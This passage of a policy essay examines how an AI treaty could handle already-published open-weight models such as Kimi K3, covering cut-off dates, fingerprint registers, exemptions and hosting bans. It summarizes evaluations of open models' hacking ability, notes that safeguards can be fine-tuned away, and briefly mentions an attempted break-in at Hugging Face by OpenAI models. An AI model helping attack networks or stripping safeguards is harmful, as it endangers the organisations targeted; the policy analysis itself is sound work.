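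Lawyers would also disagree about whether one release defeats the treaty's purpose. Another open-weight model well short of superintelligence probably doesn't defeat a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, such as the MIRI draft. But if the treaty is meant to keep hacking tools away from criminals, publishing such a tool does the irreversible damage that Article 18 is meant to prevent. A signatory can also end its Article 18 obligation by announcing that it won't join the treaty, as the United States did with the statute of the International Criminal Court in 2002.

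Negotiators can improve on this default by using Article 25, which lets states apply part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The limits on new releases could then start on the day of signature. States applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for almost half a century. However, a state can normally end provisional application just by notifying the others. A government may also have no power to stop a company from publishing weights until parliament has passed a law.

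A fixed past date avoids that problem, because governments don't have to act against anyone in the meantime. The company in the example would know in December 2027 that, from June, platforms in member states would have to treat its model as new. It would gain at most six months of hosting. The rule isn't retroactive as long as it applies only to hosting and use from June onwards and nobody punishes the company for the release.

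It would not recall any copies, though, and it deters only people who expect to profit from a lawful market. Someone who publishes a model on principle, to put it beyond the reach of governments, loses nothing and has a reason to hurry if a treaty is coming, whatever its cut-off date.

A standstill pledge could narrow this gap. When ministers opened a new round of trade negotiations at Punta del Este in 1986, they promised not to introduce trade measures during the talks that would improve their bargaining positions. Governments negotiating about AI could promise not to allow new open-weight releases above some level until the talks end. Such a pledge can take effect immediately, without ratification, but it is only a political promise unless governments back it with law.

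The best cut-off is probably the day governments announce the negotiations. The treaty should give it as a calendar date that is the same for every state. This cut-off leaves developers almost no time to rush out weights beforehand, and it is fairer than an earlier date to those who published before the announcement. Governments would have to say on that day that they intend to use it as the cut-off, because a developer who learned of it a year later could already have published weights in the meantime.

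### How the European Union treats older models

The EU has already set such a date, though for duties much milder than a ban. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with further duties for the most capable models. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. Companies that had placed a model on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under *Article 111* of the EU AI Act. The EU amended the article in 2026 but left this provision unchanged.

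Older models therefore get extra time but no permanent exemption. What matters for an open-weight model is the date it first became available in the EU, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explicitly includes availability by download. Moonshot published K3 almost a year too late for the extra time, and six days before the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break these rules.

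The EU's date gave developers less reason to rush a release than an entry-into-force date in a treaty would, because the EU's exemption was temporary. A model released on 3 August 2025 had to comply immediately, but the Commission would not impose fines until August 2026. A model released two days earlier had until August 2027 to comply, so it gained about a year without the threat of fines.

The Commission also doesn't require companies to retrain an older model or make it unlearn data where that isn't feasible, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidance. Companies do have to disclose which information is missing and justify the gap. A treaty could require the same of Moonshot or Alibaba. But these duties fall on the company that provides the model, so somebody who only has a copy of Qwen on a laptop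 has no obligations under them.

The European Union uses a different rule, clarified in the 2026 amendments, for high-risk AI systems such as certain safety components in products. If a company lawfully sold one unit of a "type and model" before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model also count as old, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, the full rules apply.

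Drafters should exempt the model rather than individual copies of its weights. A mirror of K3 made in 2029 is a new copy, but it contains exactly the same numbers as the 2026 file. If only copies made before the cut-off date were exempt, Hugging Face might lose the exemption by moving K3 to a new server.

They then have to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. For general-purpose models, the European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For K3 that would be roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost seventy times the MIRI draft's cap on further training. The EU uses this threshold to assign documentation duties, so it doesn't indicate how much further training is safe.

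The EU also treats content a system has already produced differently from content it produces later. Companies must add a machine-readable mark to AI-generated content, and they had until 2 December 2026 to start doing so for older systems. According to the law firm Cobalt, content already in circulation before 2 August doesn't need a mark, although the Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible.

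### Proving that a file is old

Every exemption for old things gives people a reason to pass off new things as old, as the ivory trade shows. Under CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, the normal permit rules do not apply to a specimen acquired before the convention covered it, if a national authority is satisfied about the date and issues a certificate. After states banned international trade in African elephant ivory from 1990, a certificate of age could determine whether a piece was legal to trade. A Philadelphia art dealer who pleaded guilty to smuggling in 2012 had arranged for new carvings to be stained to look old.

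Model weights are harder to date than ivory. A laboratory can use the radioactive carbon in ivory to estimate when the elephant died, because nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s raised the amount of it in the atmosphere. A file of weights contains no comparable evidence of its age, and its owner can change the date a computer displays for it in a few seconds.

Weights have a different advantage, which is that anyone can identify an exact copy. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit fingerprint from a file of any size, so there are about 10^77 possible fingerprints. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint as a given file. The fingerprints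 of K3's 96 files, which hold 1.6 terabytes of weights, would take up about 3 kilobytes.

A treaty body could build a public register by collecting the fingerprints of all models on the main platforms on the cut-off date. Even if each of the 2 million models on Hugging Face had a hundred files, the fingerprints would take up only 6.4 gigabytes. The body could also print a single fingerprint of the whole register in newspapers, to show later that nobody had tampered with it. The company Surety did this for its customers' documents from 1995, in the classified pages of the *New York Times*.

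The register should accept only files that anyone can download on the cut-off date. Otherwise, because a fingerprint doesn't reveal a file's contents, a company could register a secret model, publish it three years later and prove that it existed by the cut-off date.

If the cut-off is already in the past, inspectors have to reconstruct the record from platforms' upload logs and dated archives of web pages. These would probably be good enough for K3, which many people downloaded and wrote about on its first day, but much worse for an obscure model on a small site. The upload history is not always reliable, because common version-control software lets developers set the dates. These problems are a reason to start a register before anyone agrees on a treaty. A university or a foundation could do it.

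A negotiated list could serve the same purpose. Scher and colleagues point out that the parties to the Washington Naval Treaty agreed on which ships to scrap, gave each other inventories with tonnages, and promised to announce replacements. An annex to an AI treaty could list exempt models with their fingerprints. Because a few models account for so many of the downloads, a fairly short list would cover much of what people use. But each entry could start a dispute like the one over the *Mutsu*.

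Private copies cause little trouble if they are identical to a registered file. A model that somebody fine-tuned at home in 2026 and never uploaded is harder to deal with. It may predate the cut-off, but its owner has no independent evidence of that. Because it was never public, it also doesn't count as existing weights, even though the public model it was fine-tuned from does.

A treaty would also have to settle whether the exemption covers leaked weights. In early 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face that turned out to be a leaked version of one from the French company Mistral. The file was public, whether or not Mistral had agreed. Excluding leaks would make users responsible for finding out where a file came from, and developers don't always confirm leaks. Including them would be simpler, but with a late cut-off, a company could deliberately leak its own model before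 the date to have it exempted. An early cut-off would largely remove that incentive.

Altered files are the most common problem. Quantizing K3 or saving it in another format changes its fingerprint, so honest users would often fail the test. If the change was a simple conversion, the owner can name the original and the program used, and an inspector can repeat the conversion and check that the fingerprints match. This rarely works for fine-tuning, because repeating a training run takes much more computation and often gives slightly different numbers.

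Inspectors can also compare the weights directly. A fine-tuned model's weights usually remain close to its parent's, so a comparison can show that a file descends from K3, but not whether somebody trained it in 2026 or 2029. Inspectors can test the model on recent events too. If it can describe events of 2028 in detail without internet access, it must have had some training since then. Failing the test doesn't rule out later training, which may have covered only mathematics.

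Under the MIRI draft, some developers would have the opposite motive, to pass off old weights as new. A company could start from K3's weights, tell inspectors it was starting from scratch and claim the higher limit for new models. Inspectors would have a good chance of catching this, since Scher and colleagues require developers to hand over the code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP before it begins, and let inspectors ask for intermediate versions of the model. Early versions would be useful evidence because a model that starts from random numbers performs terribly at first, unlike one that starts from K3.

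Since many cases will be uncertain, drafters have to decide who carries the burden of proof. CITES puts it on the trader, who has to satisfy the authority before the exemption applies. The same approach seems reasonable for large platforms and hosting companies, because they can check a register automatically before offering a file. It would be a bad rule for individuals, most of whom could never prove when the compressed model on their laptop was made.

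## Exempting existing weights

Once a treaty body can identify existing weights, it has to decide what people may do with them. The simplest option is to let people use them as before. The MIRI draft doesn't go that far because it caps further training, but like most other drafts it lets people keep and run existing weights, even if only by not prohibiting it. There are good reasons to permit this explicitly.

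### The case for leaving them alone

Exempting existing weights spares states from making a promise they can't keep. If China and the United States each promised to clear their territory of Kimi K3, a diplomat from either country could probably find a copy in the other within a day, perhaps on a student's disk. Both governments would be in breach from the start, and each could accuse the other whenever it was convenient. The dispute could easily spread to duties that inspectors can verify, such as the limits on large training runs.

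Existing weights also allow research and testing that closed models can't easily support. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. The MIRI draft would halt AI development to give safety research more time, but some of that time would be wasted if outside researchers lost the models they study.

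Businesses and public bodies have their own reasons to use open-weight models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they can run these models privately, adapt them, and rely on them because no provider can change or discontinue them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the models can be used offline and in languages that commercial developers neglect. Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face relied partly on them to fight off an attempted break-in by OpenAI models in the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

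Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that countries without frontier developers have the most to lose from a ban. The paper shares its title with the LessWrong post on export rules. According to a count Gomes cites, China and the United States have 49 cloud regions (areas where cloud companies run data centres) with AI chips, and the rest of the world has 52. The gap in computing power is much larger. The United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, which leaves a tenth for everyone else. A ministry in Brasília can't train a rival to K3, but it can download a smaller model and adapt it to its own work.

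Exempting existing weights should make a treaty easier to ratify. If a treaty limits new training, most governments give up an industry they might have had one day, and permission to keep what is already public is one of the few things they can be offered in return. An exemption also means that legislatures don't have to pass a law that makes large numbers of their own citizens offenders, and it avoids compensation claims from companies that built products on Qwen. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* predicts that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will use whatever is available, regardless of what Washington decides. It also reports signs that Beijing may restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. If that happens, the weights already public could be the last strong ones such countries get, even without a treaty.

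Gomes also argues that restrictions can make use harder to monitor, because when governments cut off access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services and providers beyond regulators' reach. As evidence, Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months despite American export controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

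Neither example involves a ban on weights. The survey concerns office workers and public chatbots, and enforcement succeeded in the smuggling case, where prosecutors broke up the network. But the mechanism is plausible for K3. Someone who uses it through a hosting company leaves an account, a payment record and perhaps a log. If a ban closed those companies, a determined user would run K3 on private hardware and leave none of these traces, while many harmless users would give up. Gomes doesn't want a plain exemption either, and would combine open weights with controls built into chips.

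### What tests in 2026 found

Exempting existing weights assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave alone. Scher and colleagues made that judgement about the models of August 2025. Until then, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), documented criminal use of language models was mostly help with tasks like writing phishing messages and malware. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss after testing a version fine-tuned for malicious tasks and concluding that it was no more dangerous than other existing models. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this baseline shifts as new models are released. It would be a bad standard for a treaty, since every model in a long series could pass by being about as dangerous as the last, even if the danger gradually grew.

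Scher and colleagues state their own condition more strictly. A model would need controls on inference if it could cause a catastrophe just by running or if it could automate much of AI research. The 2026 hacking and biology tests are relevant only to the first criterion.

AISI gave open and closed models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 require a decade or more of it. The open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

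AISI also uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, at an estimated cost of $46 per run. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3 would presumably do worse against a competent security team.

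K3 was weaker at building exploits, the pieces of code that turn a software flaw into an attack. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and awards points for partial progress. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the security company Irregular reports a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which showed technical skill on self-contained tasks but solved none of the challenges in a test of long, connected attacks.

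On their own, the tests up to July would give moderate support to an exemption. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners tested the model before Z.ai released it under the permissive MIT licence. By October, Epoch's researchers had used it to build their one-click attacks on Firefox. Their exercise is fairly similar to ExploitBench, which also gives models the official fix for each flaw, though the browser and the set-up differ. In about three months, the evidence on open-weight models had gone from no complete browser exploits in a government test to several working ones.

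The evidence on biological weapons is thinner, and much of it measures whether a model will answer rather than how good the answer is. CAISI put a private set of sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 but didn't grade the answers for accuracy. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. It refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

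Refusals matter little for existing weights, because people can train the model to stop refusing. The knowledge in the weights matters more. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tasks, and open models are only about half a year behind the best closed ones.

In August 2025, Casper and colleagues considered it unclear how much risk open-weight models add to what closed ones already pose. That judgement is fair for biology but out of date for hacking. The best existing open-weight models now give serious help with crime, although nobody has shown that they could cause a catastrophe.

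### How a model improves without training

The weights of an exempted model stay the same, but people get better at using them, sometimes just by adding a few lines of text to the prompt. Z.ai recommends a prompt for GLM-5.2 that does little more than specify the format of the answer, and CAISI found that maths scores were 5–10% lower without it.

A bigger gain comes from letting the model work for longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex the figure was 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, it rose to 10.5 hours. They also found that the best models' figure had recently doubled every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth as much as t months of ordinary progress, where

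3.1 × 2^(t / 5.7) = 10.5

This gives t ≈ 10. Part of the gain may come from having a second try. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, but there's no obvious reason open models would behave differently.

Attackers can also try again after a failure. K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9^n, which passes 90% at 22 attempts. One success in ten gives a very rough estimate of the true rate. A real company might notice the first failed attempt, but an attacker can also target 22 different companies.

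The effect of tools is harder to measure. The same weights achieve more inside a program that lets the model run code, search the web, keep notes and recover from errors. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and thinks its results slightly understate what those models can do.

The MIRI draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Its notes on restricted research mention better inference algorithms, but the article itself singles out training methods, so someone who built a much better hacking program around K3 in 2030 would probably break no rule.

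Without a treaty, this would hardly matter. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. After two years at that pace, the best models could handle tasks about 34 times as long. Open models would be perhaps half a year behind, so hardly anyone planning an attack would bother with K3. Under a halt, K3 and its contemporaries remain among the best models anyone can download, so attackers have good reason to keep learning how to use them. Similarly, the last games for a console usually look far better than the first, although the hardware is the same, because programmers have had years to learn how to get more out of it.

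Besides giving defenders more time to patch, a halt to all development would let those with access to closed models keep their head start, provided that nobody stole or published the closed weights. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare before the newest hacking abilities spread without safeguards. That lag normally lasts a few months.

### Conditions on the exemption

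The simplest clause would permanently exempt every model on the register. Companies could plan around it, and nobody would have to test the exempted models. But if one of them later proved dangerous, a hosting company could cite the treaty and refuse to stop serving the model.

Drafters could instead exempt only models below a certain level of capability. This would require testing, but most derivatives come from a small number of base models, so a treaty body could start with the two dozen or so that matter most. If each model cost as much to run as GLM-5.2, ten runs of The Last Ones on each of 23 models would cost about $11,000. Expert staff and biological testing would cost far more, but still very little by the standards of arms control.

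The tests would have to measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its safeguards in place, so the results are a lower bound on what the model can do. The threshold should also be absolute, such as a given success rate on a fixed set of simulated networks, because one defined relative to other public models would be a moving target, like OpenAI's. But any absolute threshold would be partly arbitrary. If the treaty denied the exemption to models that complete The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts, K3 would lose it because of a single lucky run.

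In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" but sees no reason to exempt them from American safety reviews of new models. The usual objection is that a review is pointless because users can remove any safeguard. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning them, and nobody takes this as a reason to leave those models untested. This reply works better for new models than for published ones, because a developer can still fix or withhold an unpublished model after a bad result. For K3, a bad result can only change what other people do.

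A single test at the cut-off date would also miss what people later learn about a model. The treaty body could address this by periodically repeating the tests with the best prompts and tools then known. The MIRI draft provides for a conference every three years to assess the whole agreement, and Scher and colleagues say this interval may need to be shorter. If a larger token budget alone can equal ten months of progress, three years is too long for individual models. A yearly review seems reasonable, with an extra one after any serious incident.

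Regular reviews create uncertainty for people who depend on a model. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers needs to know whether doing so will still be legal next year. People would also stock up on copies before each review, and American officials would be voting on mostly Chinese models. Drafters could reduce these problems by deciding the consequences of a bad result in advance and applying them only to companies that offer a model to others. An exemption on those terms, with an absolute capability level and a yearly review, is probably the best of these options because it doesn't affect the hospital and still gives governments a way to respond.

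### When an exempted model proves dangerous

Suppose the MIRI draft enters into force in June 2028 and K3 is still public. In March 2030, a university group finds that K3 can guide a person with ordinary laboratory training through the steps where beginners trying to make a dangerous virus usually fail. This takes a new agent program and some carefully written prompts, without any retraining. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that frontier developers and the British and American testing institutes already treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern.

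A closed model's developer could fix a safety problem within days. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version of the OpenAI model, with its separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. After SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October 2026, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November. A developer can also act after release. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. Moonshot could publish a safer version of K3, but the old version would still work.

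Under the MIRI draft, the university's discovery would depend partly on luck, because no article requires the coalition's technical body to test K3. Article XIII lets the body require tests of models that come from declared training within the treaty's limits. K3 predates the treaty, so the article would cover only a new version that somebody made by post-training K3 in a declared run. The notes say the body should keep watch partly because someone might find better prompting methods, and its staff could download K3 like anyone else.

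Under Article III, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can also immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it.

None of these powers addresses this case. A lower limit on post-training would stop people from making K3 more dangerous, but it is already dangerous enough. A lower cluster-size threshold would bring more machines under inspection, but the inspectors look for training, and running K3 is legal. The third power is the most promising. States may not host or publish banned research, so a ban on research into such agent programs might at least slow the spread of this one. But the draft restricts only research that advances superintelligence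 or undermines verification, and instructions for making a virus do neither. The draft's provisions on sabotage and military action also apply only to superintelligence.

The Executive Council could still amend the treaty quickly, because amendments take effect as soon as its members agree. But the two governments would be creating a new power during an emergency, when each might suspect the other of using the scare to hurt its companies.

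Two additions would fill most of the gap. The treaty could require its technical body to test the main exempted models every year with their safeguards removed. It could also let the Director-General suspend a named model's exemption for thirty days, under the same procedure as the other emergency powers. If K3's exemption were suspended, hosting and cloud companies would have to stop offering it for that period. That would cut off people who have never downloaded K3 and can't run it themselves, but not a group that has both the file and the hardware.

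Publishing an order to suspend K3 would show would-be attackers which file to look for. Security researchers have the same problem with software flaws, so they usually tell the manufacturer before the public. The technical body could likewise begin by warning health agencies and suppliers of biological materials in confidence. It would need a rule on how long to wait before publishing the order, because hosting companies can't act on it until they see it.

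### Defence in place of recall

Since governments can't get K3 back, they have to make its help less useful. This is possible in biology because an attacker needs genetic material, equipment and practice as well as instructions. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes an analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. The analysts think governments may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but mostly have to deter a state programme. Exempting a model like the K3 of 2030 gives up much of the control over information, so control over materials becomes more important. Many companies that make DNA to order already check each order against known dangerous sequences. An attacker with an unguarded model would probably ask it how to get around those checks, so governments should test them against the exempted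 models.

Screening also suits a treaty much better than deletion, because states could check whether others were complying. DNA suppliers are businesses with addresses and order records, and inspectors can send them test orders. States could accept a duty to screen all orders in exchange for the exemption.

Speed matters most in defending against hacking. Epoch's attacks on Firefox worked because the fixes were public before users had received them. If a software maker publishes a fix only when it ships the update, an attacker with GLM-5.3 loses that head start, except against users who delay installing the update. The simulated networks that K3 can take over are weakly defended, so basic measures such as watching for alarms and separating important systems would stop many of the attacks it can manage now. Larger companies can run exempted models against their own networks before criminals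 do. A small hospital or town council often has nobody to do this, so governments would have to pay for the work or do it themselves.

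## Banning the hosting and redistribution of existing weights

A hosting ban would let people keep and run the weights they already have, so governments would enforce it mainly against companies and wouldn't have to search private disks. It wouldn't be retroactive, because hosting is an ongoing activity. Miotti's proposed ban mentions only "transfer" and doesn't specify any of the details.

### Who would receive the order

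If a treaty took effect on 1 June 2028 and Kimi K3 was on its list of models that nobody may distribute, the first orders would go to the model platforms Hugging Face, in the United States, and ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China. Each would delete the listed files, including mirrors on users' personal accounts, and check new uploads against a register of fingerprints. That would catch exact copies, but not compressed or fine-tuned versions. Hugging Face can count Qwen's derivatives today because uploaders usually declare which model they started from, but a ban would give them a good reason to stop declaring it.

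Adapters, the most common derivatives, need a separate decision because they contain none of the original weights. It would be reasonable to leave most of them online and remove those that strip out safeguards.

The next orders would go to companies that run open models for customers. These companies send out answers but not the weights, so a clause that forbids only redistribution would not affect them. If the clause also covers serving the model, a company can comply simply by no longer selling access to K3, and inspectors can check by trying to buy it. For a model as large as K3, ending this access would matter more than the deletion at Hugging Face, because few people own a server that can run it at full size. It would hardly matter for a small model like Qwen3-8B.

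Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out machines on which customers can install any software they like. The cloud company usually can't see which model a customer is running, and many customers pay for that privacy. It could forbid K3 in its terms and close an account after a tip-off, but much of the use of K3 on rented machines would continue.

Companies that build products on open models are harder to find. Airbnb's customer-service agent runs on Qwen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb doesn't distribute Qwen, so a hosting ban would cover it only if drafters extended the ban to commercial use. A company that ships the weights inside an app does distribute them. Most companies of either kind would obey a clear order, but some may not know which models they are running. The House Committee on Homeland Security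 (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, warns that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Replacing the model can then take months. Companies would therefore need time to list the models they use, and their suppliers would have to tell them which models each product contains.

A file-sharing network such as BitTorrent has no central server that a government could order to remove a file. Users who have the file send pieces of it to others, who can find them with a short code calculated from the file's contents. The French company Mistral published its first model this way in 2023. Governments can act against sites that list the codes and prosecute sharers they manage to identify, but the file stays available as long as a few people keep sharing it. K3's size is no great obstacle, since its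 1.6 terabytes take about a day and a half to download over a 100-megabit connection.

The register of fingerprints would make underground copies of K3 easier to trust, because anyone could use it to check that nobody had tampered with a copy they got from a stranger. Keeping the register secret wouldn't do much to prevent this, since Hugging Face already displays the fingerprints of the large files it hosts, and people can save them before the ban.

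Someone with K3 on a private disk would have no new duty except not to pass it on. Giving the disk to a friend would be illegal but would probably go undetected.

### What a ban could achieve

Of the three possible aims of a hosting ban, ending open commercial use is the most achievable. Companies would probably comply, because they have contracts, auditors and employees who might report them, and most could switch to a permitted model. If the ban covered serving and commercial use, K3 would probably disappear from price lists and corporate software in member states within a year or so. This would reduce the money available for improving K3 and the tools around it. It would do much less for safety, because ordinary commercial uses, such as a hotel chain's chatbot, are not the main danger.

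A ban would also slow uptake by new users, though nobody can say by how much. Downloads are concentrated in a few models that people find through a few large platforms. A student who wants a model for a project would pick one still available there, and so would many petty fraudsters. Someone who specifically wanted K3 in 2030 would have to look for it, judge whether the copy was genuine and break the law. These obstacles are small, but they would put off people who weren't very committed.

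Against determined actors the ban would fail. They need only one copy, and past removals of widely copied files have rarely eliminated every copy. A simple calculation shows why. If n people hold the file and each has an independent chance p of sharing it again, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)^n

If 10,000 people hold the file and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing it, the probability that nobody does is about 0.00005. For even odds that nobody shares it, each holder's chance would have to be below about one in 14,000. These inputs are guesses, but K3 would remain available under any plausible values.

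Some attackers also already have copies. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Committee on Homeland Security, relying on public reports, says the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. If Hugging Face were ordered to stop hosting the model in 2028, the attacker would still have both the tool and the model.

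MacCarthy is more optimistic, arguing that bad actors would have to get a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a company like Amazon, and that American law can reach both. MacCarthy compares banned models to illegal goods on the dark web, which ordinary people and companies avoid even though they could find them. This is a good argument that a ban would slow new users, but it doesn't account for determined actors, who could use file-sharing networks, private copies and rented machines whose owners don't check what is running on them.

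### One country that stays out

If the United States, China and almost every other country joined the treaty but one country with decent data centres did not, a company there could keep K3 online. Even then, commercial use in member states would barely recover, because a company like Airbnb would still break the law at home by using K3, wherever it got the file.

A well-known foreign site would remove most of the delay for new users, because it would be about as easy to use as Hugging Face and a search engine would find it in seconds. The host would have to pay to transfer 16 petabytes a month if K3 were downloaded ten thousand times, but it could let a file-sharing network carry most of that load. It could also sell access to K3 as a running service, which would help people who have no suitable hardware.

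Member states could order internet providers to block the site and payment companies to stop serving it. A treaty duty to block sites would be much easier to carry out in China, which has a national filtering system, than in the United States, which has nothing comparable. Trade pressure might work better. MacCarthy considers offshore companies and facilities the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperation with China, supported by making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market.

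If China stayed outside the treaty, the ban would achieve very little, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and ModelScope would go on offering them. Other governments may also have reasons to stay out. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, roughly a state's control over the technology it depends on. A government that had built its services on Qwen might see a hosting ban as a threat to that control.

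### The American debate of 2026

In the summer of 2026, American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models without a treaty. Moonshot had just announced K3 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. According to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarizes Axios reporting, officials were considering procurement limits, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without necessarily banning them.

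The argument was largely about trade and intellectual property. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and additions to the Commerce Department's Entity List were possible. Uren also quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

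Putting a lab on the Entity List seems unlikely to block American access to its published weights, because the list mainly restricts what others may export to the listed company. ChinaTechNews says a designation would effectively block American access to a lab's technology without a licence. However, Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, is already on the list, yet GLM-5.2 appeared on Hugging Face and the American government's testers downloaded it from there.

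On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter against restrictions on open weights. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports 77 signatories, and a later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, let customers control their own data, and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. They concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse" but don't consider this a reason for a ban. Many of them host or sell open models, so they had financial as well as principled reasons to sign. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence had attracted attention.

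Anthropic didn't sign. On 27 July, the day K3's weights came out, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on the company's website saying that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei distinguishes two dangers. The greater one is that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful AI, which it may never publish. The other is misuse by criminals or terrorists, and Amodei points out that these people "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban on company use would therefore protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attacks.

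Amodei's alternative, which came too late for K3, is to restrict chip sales to China, act against industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would have to be global, with China's participation.

Critics disputed that this was far from a ban. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and argues that the company wants to ban everything that makes such models good. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint about distillation odd from an industry that has faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. The firm also argues that fear of the wrong state's capabilities may be sound American policy but isn't a safety argument. According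 to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned more generally of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

Masnick has a point about testing. Under a strict test, testers would have to assume that users will remove a model's safeguards, and all the strongest open models might then fail. But Amodei's objection to a ban on company use doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, and it is contrary to the company's commercial interest.

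Some people who worry about AI takeover also saw no need for a ban yet. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually, but would rather wait than use political capital on a ban now, because closed models are ahead and so give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. Political capital may also matter in treaty negotiations, where a dispute over Qwen could use up goodwill needed to agree limits on new training.

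### Restricting companies while downloads continue

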